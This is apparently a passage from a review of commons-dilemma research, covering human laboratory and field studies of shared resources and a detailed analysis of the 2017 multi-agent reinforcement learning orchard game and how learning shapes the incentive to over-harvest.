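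All groups went back to open access in the third round. Groups that had tried plots collected roughly 40 to 55% more than in their first round, but the gains were unequal. In groups that had voted for plots, the people who had voted for them kept harvesting cautiously, while those who had voted against took more. A small amount of restraint can therefore transfer resources from careful users to greedy ones.

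Groups can also create their own territories. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, kept the resource open to all in every round but let some groups talk face to face. Those groups informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly, while silent groups depleted the resource quickly each time. People who had previously played with private plots copied that arrangement. Newcomers took a round longer to do as well but invented a greater variety of rules. Learning agents in the 2017 orchard also came to occupy territories, but without any agreement.

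*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) compared talk with fines in a similar game. Thirty-three groups of five each played six four-minute periods on a screen that started with 210 tokens. Good management could raise a group's harvest to about 665 tokens. In three consecutive periods, groups could chat by text beforehand, fine one another during play, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. Each fine took one token from the person who imposed it and two from the target.

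Groups that began without either option took every token on the screen in about 90 seconds in the first period, and even faster in the next two. Chat raised the harvest by about 92 tokens per period, from a base of about 300. Groups often agreed to wait for a set time before taking any tokens, so that the resource could grow. Groups that had chatted in the first three periods continued to do well when they could no longer chat.

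Fines on their own did not increase the harvest. When groups that had played without talk or fines gained the ability to fine, they ended up with significantly fewer tokens. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of interpreting a fine without words, since it could be a complaint about how fast someone was harvesting, where, or how much they had taken in total. People who received a fine slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else if it had not. Some also retaliated, and participants in groups that could not talk gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not fining.

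Even with chat available, fines seem to have done lasting harm. Groups that had used both chat and fines did worse once they lost both, whereas groups that had only chatted did not do worse after losing chat. The drop occurred in groups that had actually used fines, but those groups may have had more trouble to begin with.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list several possible reasons why talk works so well, including a better understanding of the problem, a sense of belonging to a group, and the chance to judge who is likely to cooperate. These are hard to separate because one conversation can provide all of them.

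### An allocation rule found by reinforcement learning

People can also do better without talking or fining one another if somebody else controls who gets what. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested this with groups of four people online in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. A learning system set the rule for sharing out the resource, and the participants made their own decisions.

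The pool starts with 200 units, which is also its maximum. In each round, a manager shares out units from the pool. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before the next round. If the manager gives out all 200 units equally, each player gets 50 and can keep about 14 with the pool still refilling to 200. Over 40 rounds, the group could take home nearly 2,300 units this way. If everyone kept everything in the first round, the group would get 200 units and the game would end.

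Equal shares give a selfish player little reason to return anything. A returned unit grows to 1.4 units, but the four players split the result, so the player who returned it gets back only 0.35 in the next round. The researchers compared this rule with a proportional one, where a player's share depends on how much they returned in the previous round. Since the proportional rule gives out the whole pool, a player who returns one unit gets 1.4 back, at least until the pool reaches its maximum. In effect, each player has a private account, much like a private plot on the foraging screen. But a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing for the rest of the game.

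The researchers also tried an even mixture of the two rules, and then a rule found by reinforcement learning. To train the learning system, they first built neural networks that imitated how several hundred groups of people had played. The system practised managing these simulated players, and its reward was the total they took home. It then managed games with new human players.

| Allocation rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players still active |
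|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Found by reinforcement learning | 65% | About 36% |

Forty groups played under each rule. The learned rule kept only slightly more games going than the proportional rule, and kept all four players active only slightly more often than the mixed rule, but its lead was larger on the two measures combined. Koster and colleagues report that players gained about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three, with much less inequality.

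The learned rule typically cut off players who returned nothing for between one and five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. The researchers copied the second feature in a simple formula. If the pool contains $R$ units, the weight on equal shares is

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

and the rest of the weight goes to proportional shares. With 190 units in the pool, equal shares get about a third of the weight. With 180 they get a tenth, and with 150 almost none. So the rule is proportional until the pool is nearly full.

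In a second experiment, this formula did about as well as the learned rule and produced less inequality. In a third, players earned somewhat more under a retrained version of the learning system than under the formula, but their earnings were again less equal. Players preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

The players had the same opportunity to take from the pool under every rule, yet the share of games that survived ranged from 5% to 65%. This is strong evidence that success depends on the rules as well as the people. It is weaker evidence about fisheries, because the manager in this game could see exactly what each player returned and could cut anyone off at no cost. Even with these advantages, about a third of the games under the learned rule collapsed.

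### Ostrom's design principles and the Maine lobster fishery

Outside the laboratory, people often have to write and enforce the rules themselves. Janssen's *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources* describes how Ostrom and her collaborators coded hundreds of field cases to find which rules worked best. No single rule did, so Ostrom looked instead for broader features that long-lasting arrangements shared. She published them as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons*.

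In the lasting cases that Ostrom studied, it is generally clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help to change them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government accepts the users' right to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, organisation has several layers, with local groups inside regional ones. Ostrom observed these regularities in cases that had already lasted, so following them does not guarantee success.

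The Maine lobster fishery has most of these features. The anthropologist James Acheson spent decades documenting how the lobster fishers of each harbour treat the nearby water as their own. An outsider who sets traps there may first find a warning, such as a knot tied around the buoy. If that fails, the locals cut the traps loose. Enforcing territories this way is illegal, but it limits the number of users and starts with a mild penalty.

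Fishers also protect the breeding stock. When they catch a female carrying eggs, they cut a small notch in her tail and put her back, and nobody may land a notched lobster even when she has no eggs. State law bans the sale of undersized lobsters and of very large ones, which produce the most eggs. Since 1995, the state has divided the coast into zones with elected councils, where licence holders can vote on trap limits.

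Maine's lobster catches grew enormously from the late 1980s under local management, which federal fisheries scientists had reason to doubt could work. According to Acheson and colleagues, whom Ostrom quotes, the scientists thought a species needs the same rules throughout its range, and lobsters live from Newfoundland to the Carolinas. The growth was not all due to the local rules, because the water also became warmer and cod, which eat young lobsters, became scarce.

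A better comparison is with Maine's own groundfish, such as cod. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues point out that fishers did not create comparable rules for groundfish. Many of the same harbours were involved, so it's unlikely that lobster fishers were just more public-spirited. Lobster traps stay where their owners put them, under buoys in the owner's colours, and most lobsters are caught close to shore, so anyone passing can see who is fishing where. Cod swim long distances, and boats chase them out of sight of the harbour, which makes it much harder to monitor the catch or keep strangers out.

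### Fisheries and forests that people failed to protect

The northern cod stock of Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s, and the closure of the fishery hurt thousands of fishing families and related businesses. The Canadian government controlled the fishery, as Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues note, so it wasn't an unregulated commons like Hardin's pasture. One of Hardin's remedies was an authority with the power to impose restraint, but the government, which had that power, failed to limit catches enough and even subsidised new boats.

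State control has also destroyed local arrangements that were working. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Ostrom, local users' rules lost their legal standing, but governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones. State-owned forests became, in practice, open to anyone. Local people also had less reason to leave trees standing, since they could no longer count on benefiting from them later. Researchers documented such harm in Thailand, Nepal, India and several parts of Africa.

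Ostrom also cites Lam's comparison of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers had built some from mud, rocks, timber and sticks, while government agencies ran others with modern concrete and iron works. Despite their simpler construction, the farmers' systems supported more crops a year and higher yields.

One possible reason is that outside control can weaken people's own willingness to help. Cardenas (2000) reviews evidence for this, including a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept nuclear waste in their community when nobody offered them compensation. Accepting nuclear waste is very different from sharing a fishery, but the result is a reason to be careful about adding fines or payments to an arrangement that already works.

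Community rights can fail too. Vollan and colleagues ran a field experiment among farmers in southern Namibia, modelled on a government programme that gives some communal farmers access to resettlement farms. Collective property rights at first raised incomes and improved the condition of the land. But the shares were unequal, people resented this, and the benefits shrank over time when enforcement was imperfect. A substantial number of participants destroyed other people's grazing even though it cost them money, which neither selfishness nor public spirit explains.

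### How routine is success?

These cases refute the claim that people who share a resource are bound to ruin it, but they don't show that people routinely manage one well. Ostrom claimed only that overuse is not an "inescapable outcome", and acknowledged that many commons dilemmas continue.

It's difficult to estimate from field studies how often groups manage shared resources successfully. Researchers can visit an irrigation system that has lasted for centuries and interview the people who run it, but if villagers ruined a pasture three hundred years ago and moved away, there may be nothing left to study. Long-lived cases can therefore show what survivors have in common, but not how many similar groups failed. Collapses that make the news aren't a representative sample either.

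Results from laboratory experiments include failures as well as successes, and groups that do not communicate fail very often. Every group in the 2008 foraging experiment used up its entire resource in the first round. Most participants in these experiments were American students who played for an hour or two, but Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues report that Cardenas reproduced the main results with villagers in rural Colombia. Experiments in other field settings found similar averages, with much more variation from place to place.

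People usually manage shared resources much better once they can talk, although the twelve-person experiment suggests that this isn't always true. The ability to punish is less reliable: it helped most when people had agreed on what they were punishing, and did little or nothing for groups that had never spoken. Exclusion and private plots can work without talk, but someone has to enforce them.

Whether a shared resource lasts also depends on how fast it regrows and who uses it. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a game in which a resource that regrows fast enough should survive even if its users are selfish. In the laboratory, however, sustaining the resource required both fast regrowth and enough group members who had shown, in a separate, earlier task, that they would follow a costly rule.

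Well-designed regulation can reduce over-use without benefiting every user. Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing regulations to protect the commons*, tested an access fee with a subsidy, tradable quotas and non-tradable quotas. In theory, each would cut use to the same target without hurting any user. In the experiment, all three cut use about equally well, but none made every user better off. This may be one reason groups don't always adopt a good rule when they have the chance. For example, eleven of the twenty groups in the on-screen foraging experiment voted against private plots.

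The choice of human comparison therefore matters a lot when judging reinforcement learning agents. Independent learners that can't make agreements are much more like the silent groups than like Maine's lobster fishers. If these agents strip an orchard, they are doing what most people do under similar conditions.

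## The 2017 commons game: twelve learning agents in a simulated orchard

Perolat and colleagues based their orchard on foraging games in which groups of people, playing without talking, had harvested everything on the screen. Game theory can't readily predict the outcome of such a game, because a player moving around a grid in real time has far too many possible policies to list and compare. The researchers therefore trained reinforcement learning agents to play it and recorded how the group behaved. They wanted to know how agents behave when they learn alongside other learners, rather than how best to train them.

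### The orchard and the beam

The commons game takes place on a two-dimensional grid. Some squares grow apples, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. An episode lasts 1,000 steps (Perolat and colleagues mention 1,100 when describing one video). Then the orchard returns to its initial state, however badly the agents have damaged it.

After an agent takes an apple, another can grow on the same square. The chance of this at each step depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares.

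| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

For example, in an isolated, plus-shaped patch of five apple squares, every square is within two squares of all the others. If an agent always leaves three apples and picks each new one as it appears, each of the two empty squares has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, so the patch yields about 100 apples over an episode. If the agent leaves only one apple, each of the four empty squares has a 1% chance, and the yield is about 40. If it takes all five at the start, it gets 5 apples and the patch stays bare until the next episode.

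*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of test games that includes a later version of this orchard. It points out that an agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. An agent in a group does have a reason, because another agent may take the apple first.

Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam is 5 squares wide. Perolat and colleagues give its length as 10 squares for their main run and 20 in their appendix. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the removed agent can't collect apples, and the one that fired has spent time chasing and aiming when it could have been picking.

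The beam differs from the fines in the human experiment, where a participant paid one token to take two from somebody else. Perolat and colleagues argue that the beam is more realistic because it has an effect within the game and not just on the scores. In the published reviews, one reviewer called this probably the least clear part of the paper and couldn't see why one arrangement was more realistic than the other, when they might simply be different incentives.

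The choice of a beam over the fines used in the laboratory affects how to read the results, because a beam removes some harvesters from the orchard and a fine doesn't. The beam isn't far-fetched, since real users sometimes stop rivals from harvesting, as Maine's lobster fishers do when they cut an outsider's traps loose.

### How the agents learn

In the main experiments, twelve agents learn at the same time, each by deep Q-learning from its own observations and rewards. An agent sees a window of coloured squares that extends 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Each agent sees itself as blue and all the others as red, so it can't tell by sight which rival has just stripped a patch and would struggle to single out the agents that over-harvest most.

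Each agent has eight actions: four for moving, two for turning, one for firing the beam and one for standing still. Its neural network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and the discount factor is 0.99. At first the agents choose every action at random, so each fires its beam about once every eight steps. The share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten.

The same reviewer doubted that the problem needed deep learning, saying that a simple linear estimate would probably have been enough and that such a small network isn't really deep. This is a fair complaint about how the paper motivates its method, but it doesn't cast doubt on how the agents behaved. If simpler learners would behave the same way, the result would apply more widely.

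### Four measures of a group's outcome

When one agent learns alone, its reward measures how well it is doing. When twelve learn together, each agent can get better at picking apples while all of them earn less reward. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four measures of the whole group. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in an episode and $R^i$ the number of apples agent $i$ collects.

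Efficiency is the group's harvest per step, averaged over episodes:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N H}\sum_{i<j} \left|R^i - R^j\right|$$

Here $H$ is the group's total harvest, and the sum counts each pair of agents once. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one of the twelve collects everything.

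Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. If $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ does so, then

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right]$$

A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives a value of about 500. If the harvest is steady but the apples run out halfway through, the value is about 250.

Peace is the average number of agents in play. If $k_t$ agents are out of the game at step $t$, then

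$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\right]$$

With twelve agents and no hits, peace is 12.

Another reviewer considered these measures among the most interesting parts of the work, and other researchers have continued to use them, but they are easy to misread. Sustainability depends only on when apples are picked, so a group that picks very few apples at a steady rate gets the same value as one that picks many just as steadily. None of the four measures shows whether agents are restrained. An orchard can last because agents leave apples on the trees or because few agents are around to pick them, and the sustainability figure would look the same.

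### A lone agent conserves its apples

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent by itself on a small map, where an agent moving at random will sometimes take every apple. Its harvest rose steadily with training, and it came close to learning the best route around the trees. So this kind of agent can learn that leaving some apples increases its harvest, at least when no other agent will take them.

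Perolat and colleagues say that a lone agent that strips its own orchard could always do better by harvesting more sustainably. That depends on the discount factor, as in Clark's argument about a sole owner of a slow-growing stock. On the plus-shaped patch, leaving three apples unharvested yields about 0.1 apples per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that future harvest is worth about 10 apples now, far more than the three the agent could take immediately. At 0.9 it is worth only about 1, so the agent would do better to take all three.

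The twelve-agent runs used larger maps. Perolat and colleagues designed the main one so that a single agent can't remove all the apples, while several together can do it fairly easily. This makes the effect of crowding easy to see, but it also means the lone agent and the twelve were tested on different maps. On the large map, the trees would have survived a lone agent even if it had never learned to hold back.

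### Plenty, depletion and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, the twelve agents leave the orchard in good health. Perolat and colleagues call this phase naïvety. The agents at first wander around and collect any apples they happen on, then learn to head for the places where apples are densest. They also learn not to fire the beam, because they detect no benefit from it. The group's harvest is already close to the highest it will reach.

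Peace rises during this phase as the agents stop using the beam. Part of the rise must come from the agents taking fewer random actions, and so firing fewer random beams. Those early random beams would have kept some harvesters out of the orchard, so clumsiness may not be the only reason the apples lasted at the start. Perolat and colleagues don't estimate how much the beams contributed.

The second phase, called tragedy, begins at about episode 900. By then the agents have become so good at finding apples that they take them faster than the trees can replace them. Sustainability drops suddenly and the total harvest falls with it. At the lowest point, the agents collect less than half as many apples per episode as they did when they were acting at random. In one video from this phase, the orchard has no apples left after about 500 steps, and the agents have nothing to collect for the rest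 of the episode.

Recovery starts at about episode 1,500, in a phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. When apples are very scarce, an agent can gain by hitting a rival, because the rival then can't take an apple that both could reach. The agents learn to do this, and over time they also do it when apples are more plentiful. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability return to their pre-collapse levels and end slightly above them.

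After thousands of episodes, the group harvests only slightly more than it did when its agents had learned very little, although the name "maturity" suggests that they have learned to manage the commons. Perolat and colleagues compare the recovered harvest with the group's own earlier harvests, not with the most that twelve agents could have collected. In the human token game, researchers could state a group's earnings as a share of the maximum, but there is no such figure here, so it isn't clear how good the recovered state is.

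The reviewer who questioned the beam also asked how many runs were averaged to produce the curves and what the shading around them meant. Without that information, it is hard to know how much the turning points at episodes 900 and 1,500 would vary between runs.

### Fewer harvesters, not more restraint

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active agents. An agent that is hit can't pick apples for 25 steps, so hits reduce harvesting and give the trees time to regrow. The remaining agents can then pick freely with less risk of running out. Keeping a quarter of the twelve agents out of the orchard on average requires 120 hits per episode, or ten per agent.

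Agents trained on the same map without the beam ended with considerably lower sustainability and frequently used up the apples before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery, since nothing else differed between the two runs. It also means that trial and error alone didn't teach these agents to leave apples on shared trees.

Wu and Silva (2026) still used the three-phase account in *Gossip Agents* to introduce the game, which they call Harvest, and said that sustainability emerges through the exclusion of competitors, not voluntary restraint. However, their own standard learners never reached the third phase. They trained ten independent deep Q-learners for 10,000 episodes in an orchard where agents could also remove one another with a beam. Averaged over ten runs, the harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then declined to roughly 50.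 Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, which is what a steady harvest would give if it stopped about halfway through an episode.

Too little conflict can't explain why the harvest didn't recover, because these agents removed one another more often than agents in any other group in the study. In the other groups, an agent's reward depended partly on its reputation, which suffered if other agents saw it take one of the last two apples in view and improved if they saw it spare one. Those groups collected more than 110 apples per agent. The baseline's early peak of 67 was therefore far below what the orchard could produce, and the same may be true of the recovered harvest in 2017.

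*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for standard independent learners in Harvest. The learners' harvest rose sharply, then fell and settled well below its peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents alongside others that received extra reward for firing the beam. The agents without the extra reward also learned to fire quickly at anyone nearby, but they still harvested unsustainably. Apples in that version of the game regrow with a chance of at most 0.025 per step, a quarter of the highest rate in the 2017 game, so removing a few harvesters for a short time would help less.

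Depletion therefore looks like a robust result, but recovery looks much less robust. The studies differ in too many ways to show why. Wu and Silva's agents, for instance, could see only five squares in each direction and had a different kind of network. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, wrote that its approach had not yet produced robust cooperation in games with more than two players.

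A removal beam can even hinder cooperation. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) had 24 agents share a field of berries that ripened faster when more of the berries were the same colour. Agents could recolour berries but differed in which colour they preferred. The agents established a common colour more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the beam. That task requires many agents to work together, though, while over-harvesting in the orchard can be reduced mainly by having fewer agents pick.

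### One agent with the only beam

Perolat and colleagues also looked for agents that protect part of the orchard for themselves. They reasoned that an agent would need some advantage to keep others out, so they gave the beam to just one of the twelve. It learned to control an area and drive other agents away. In a typical episode, this area was in the lower left corner of the map. Across repeated runs, the agent with the beam covered less of the map than the other eleven but collected more apples.

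The apples in its territory generally lasted. The other agents depleted the rest, which was most of the map.

This is the clearest case of restraint in the twelve-agent experiments, since the agent with the beam could have stripped its territory and didn't. Much like the lone agent on the small map, it could leave an apple and benefit when more grew nearby, because nobody else could reach them. When groups of people divided up the space in a similar game, each person had a share, but here only one agent had private territory because it was the only one with a weapon. The commons outside that territory collapsed as before.

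### Walls and inequality

In the next experiment all twelve agents had beams again, and Perolat and colleagues used four maps to vary how easy it was to keep others out. On the first, walls divided the apples into regions with one entrance each. The second had the same kind of regions, but the apples in the top left one were closer together and so regrew faster. The third had two more entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls. The first, third and fourth maps had the same number of apples in the same places, so differences in their results must come from the walls.

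Rewards were less equal where agents could more easily keep others out. An agent that learned early how to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time. If, for example, four agents each held an equally rich region and the other eight got nothing, equality would be 0.33.

The equality measure would have the same value whether one agent won every episode or a different agent won each time. To distinguish these cases, Perolat and colleagues picked the most successful agent from the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training. On the map with equal, single-entrance regions, it stayed ahead for a while and then lost its lead. On the map with one richer region, the others never caught up. On the two maps that were harder to defend, early success brought no such advantage.

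An early lead therefore lasted only where one region was better than the others. This is plausible because an agent that learns late to guard an entrance can still find an equally good region if all of them are alike, but not if an earlier learner already holds the single best one. The experiment included only one unequal map, so it can't establish how large the difference between regions has to be for an early lead to last.

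Later benchmarks have kept these rooms. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games for groups of learning agents, includes a map with two rooms, each with several patches of apples and a single entry. Agapiou and colleagues write that an agent that can defend such a room turns a difficult multi-agent learning problem into a much easier single-agent one. They add that agents could in principle harvest just as much in total, with less inequality, by taking turns, but the researchers have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

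### What the Schelling diagrams compare

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to study the incentives that training had created. They treated each agent as making a single choice, between a policy that uses the beam and one that doesn't. They then simulated the twelve agents with different mixes of the two kinds of policy and recorded the average return for each kind.

After 500 episodes, during the phase of plenty, both kinds of agent earn less when one more of the others goes without the beam. Each agent that fires therefore helps the rest on balance, presumably because its hits leave more apples for those still in play. Economists call such an effect on others' payoffs an externality.

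After 3,000 episodes, an agent that uses the beam earns more than one that doesn't, however many others use it. Using the beam is therefore the dominant choice, and the Nash equilibrium is for all twelve agents to use it. But according to Perolat and colleagues, the group's average return is highest when only five agents use it. One reviewer thought the same curve peaked at six. Either way, the group would do better if some agents stopped using the beam, even though no agent gains by stopping.

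The externality has also changed by this stage. When more than five agents go without the beam, each additional one raises the returns of agents that use it and lowers the returns of those that don't. The single-beam experiment suggests that this happens because agents with beams can keep unarmed agents out of the best places, and each additional unarmed agent further crowds the rest of the orchard.

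So the late diagram shows that using the beam is dominant, but this is no evidence that taking typically dominates restraint, because using the beam is not the same as harvesting fast. An agent that never fires may still strip every patch it finds, and the agent that held a territory used the beam and conserved its apples.

Their appendix has similar diagrams for fast and slow agents, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and large and small neural networks. The comparison of fast and slow agents is the most relevant to over-use, but even a slow agent can take the last apple in a patch. Hughes and colleagues later compared restrained and unrestrained agents more directly, by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left.

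The late diagram still shows a social dilemma, but it is about conflict. Each agent gains from using the beam, and the group uses it more than is good for its members. In the human experiments with fines, groups had a related problem when fees and fines cancelled out their gains from using the resource less.

### Is trial and error enough?

Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error learning, without advanced cognitive abilities, "may sometimes be sufficient" for using a commons effectively. The orchard sometimes recovered even though the agents, unlike people, couldn't bargain, build a consensus, think about one another's thoughts or appeal to local officials. Perolat and colleagues also note that some nonhuman organisms solve problems of this kind.

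One convincing example is enough to support such a modest claim, but whether this is one depends on what counts as effective use. The agents kept the trees producing apples without any instruction to care about the orchard or one another. However, the designers supplied the beam, and without it the same learners depleted the orchard. The agents learned by trial and error that they benefited from removing competitors. This incidentally protected the trees, because removed rivals could not harvest.

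The reviewer who questioned the beam also doubted that it made sense to connect these results to human cognition. The draft had suggested that simple forms of adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more to success or failure than people had appreciated. The reviewer replied that a behavioural economist studying the problem would hardly ignore either, and asked for citations to support the comparison. The reviewer seems right to criticise the claim to novelty, since Ostrom, for example, had paid close attention to the structure of the resource in her field research.

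Another reviewer found the conclusions correct and reasonable but wanted numerical comparisons with earlier work, and both asked for the code. The missing comparison matters for the social science because Perolat and colleagues showed only that their agents produced outcomes broadly like those in human experiments, such as depletion and territories. They didn't measure whether the agents depleted the orchard as fast as people would, or how the harvest gains from territories compared with those in human groups.

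Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, later placed the 2017 game among several models that gave "hints of emergent institutions". They use "institution" to mean a system of rules, norms or beliefs, and argue that a solution has to change the behaviour of a critical fraction of the group. The beam did change the group's behaviour, but the 2017 results show no sign that agents aimed it at those who took too much, as a rule against over-harvesting would require.

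Leibo and colleagues also note a problem with institutions, that each member would rather leave enforcement to somebody else. The late Schelling diagram doesn't show this problem, because an agent gains from its own use of the beam. The orchard is easier than many real commons in this way too. In the token game, a person who fined somebody paid the whole fee and shared any benefit with the group, whereas an agent in the orchard loses only a little time and gets rid of a competitor for 25 steps.

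The agents also had far more chances to learn than people do. They depleted the orchard for roughly 600 episodes before the harvest began to recover, and each episode started with full trees. The people in the on-screen foraging experiments had three to six rounds.

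## How trial-and-error learning shapes the incentive to hold back

More practice teaches an agent to leave apples on a shared tree only if leaving them has brought it more reward than picking them. The other agents' behaviour affects those rewards, but an independent learner does not track the other agents separately, so they influence its choices only through its estimates of how much reward each action brings.

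### What the estimates contain

Suppose a Q-learner comes to a patch with one apple left. After every step it adjusts its estimate of the discounted reward that follows the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is what the agent observes, $a$ is its action, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is what it observes next. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

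If the agent takes the apple, it gets a reward of 1 and then sees a bare patch. If it leaves the apple, it gets nothing now, so its estimate of the value of leaving depends entirely on what it sees next. The apple may still be there, or a rival may have taken it. Over many visits, the estimate becomes an average of these outcomes, weighted by how often each occurred. It also reflects how many of the later apples went to this agent and how many to others.

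Suppose an apple left alone becomes $v$ apples after $k$ steps, counting the original, and $n$ users share them equally. Leaving it pays for one user only if

$$\frac{\gamma^k v}{n} > 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 20 steps for 3 apples is worth 2.45 to a sole user, 1.23 to each of two users and 0.82 to each of three. Taking the apple now is worth 1, so waiting is better for one or two users but not for three, even though the three would get more in total by waiting (2.45 rather than 1). A higher discount factor wouldn't change this, because each of the three gets only one of the later apples, and a later apple is never worth more than one now.

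This calculation assumes that the apple survives the wait. If a rival has a chance $h$ of taking it at each step, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^k (1-h)^k v}{n} > 1$$

The risk of losing the apple has the same effect as heavier discounting. With two users, a risk of slightly more than 1% per step is enough to make taking the apple the better choice. Each user should therefore hold back only if the other will, as with the boats on the fragile lake. With three users, taking the apple is the better choice whatever the others do.

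### Causes of over-use and how to separate them

The division by $n$ represents the externality, since most of the benefit of a spared apple goes to others. Discounting is a separate cause of over-use. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a sole user should take the apple in this example. Both causes are part of the incentive, so even an agent that calculated the consequences perfectly would over-use the patch. The other causes depend on how agents learn.

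Delay is one obstacle to learning restraint. When an agent picks a regrown apple 20 steps after sparing the original, the update above changes only the estimate for the final step. If all estimates start at zero and the agent updates them in order, it takes at least 20 such experiences for the reward to affect the estimate for sparing the apple. Deep Q-learners replay stored experiences, which speeds this up, but an agent that nearly always takes the last apple has few useful experiences to replay. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* describes a similar problem in joint projects, where partners respond to an individual's investment too slowly for reinforcement learning to account for the response.

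Random exploration by others can also make restraint unprofitable. The agents in the 2017 orchard ended up taking a random action one step in ten, and one of their eight actions would move a neighbouring agent onto a given square. If a rival stood beside the last apple and never chose to take it, it would still have a 1.25% chance per step of taking it by accident, which is above the limit for two users. A rival wouldn't normally stand there for 20 steps, but a crowded orchard has more than one rival. Randomness doesn't always do harm, though. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* argues that it can help agents cooperate, and notes that researchers still disagree about when independent learners do so.

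Finally, an agent's partners change as they learn, a problem that *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) addresses among others. If an agent estimates an apple's chance of surviving while its rivals are clumsy, that estimate will be too high once they become fast. Later, an agent that happens to leave apples for a while gains little if its rivals have learned to grab them. Outcomes can also depend on who learns with whom. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) compares selfish learners in fixed pairs with learners that meet briefly in a large population. In repeated social dilemmas, the fixed pairs typically end up with poor outcomes, but the population can reach the best payoffs if its members have some choice of partner.

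An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Pay each agent for the full later harvest from an apple it spares, including what others pick | Agents start to spare apples |
| Discounting | Raise the discount factor of an agent that depletes its own private patch | It stops depleting the patch |
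| Delay | Pay an agent its own discounted share of the later apples as soon as it spares one | Agents start to spare apples, though the total incentive is unchanged |
| Exploration by others | Stop the other agents' random actions and continue training | Agents start to spare apples |
| Shifting partners | Freeze the other agents' policies and retrain one agent | The retrained agent holds back |

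In the last test, if the frozen agents all over-use the patch, over-using it may be the learner's best reply even when a better equilibrium exists. An experimenter should therefore also place a learner among agents that hold back. If it learns to hold back too, the group had a workable alternative that training failed to find.

In the 2017 experiments, the lone agent conserved its apples despite discounting and delay, so those two causes weren't enough to produce depletion on its small map. The only agent with a beam conserved its territory while eleven others were still learning around it. But keeping rivals out removes the externality as well as the risk from their random moves and changing habits, so this result can't show which of the three mattered most.

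In a more recent experiment on the orchard, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, 2026) trained a reward model by comparing whole episodes on a group measure such as sustainability. Agents that learned from the model's predicted reward at each step came to hold back when apples were scarce. This reward arrives without delay, but it also favours behaviour that is good for the group, so the result doesn't show that delay alone had caused the over-use.

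### Learning in simpler games

Researchers studied learners in social dilemmas well before deep reinforcement learning, often in games where some of these causes are absent. In the token game, for example, every return arrives in the same round, so delay and discounting can't explain over-use.

*Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents* (Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett, 2000) describes in detail the kind of simulation that Ostrom compared with her human groups. Each of eight agents had four, eight or sixteen rules for deciding how many tokens to put into the shared account. Under one rule, an agent added a token if its total return had risen and withdrew one if that return had fallen. Other rules compared the average returns on the two accounts, as some human participants had reported doing, or matched the group's average investment. An agent followed one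 rule at a time but tracked what its other rules would have earned, and at set intervals it switched to the rule with the highest average return.

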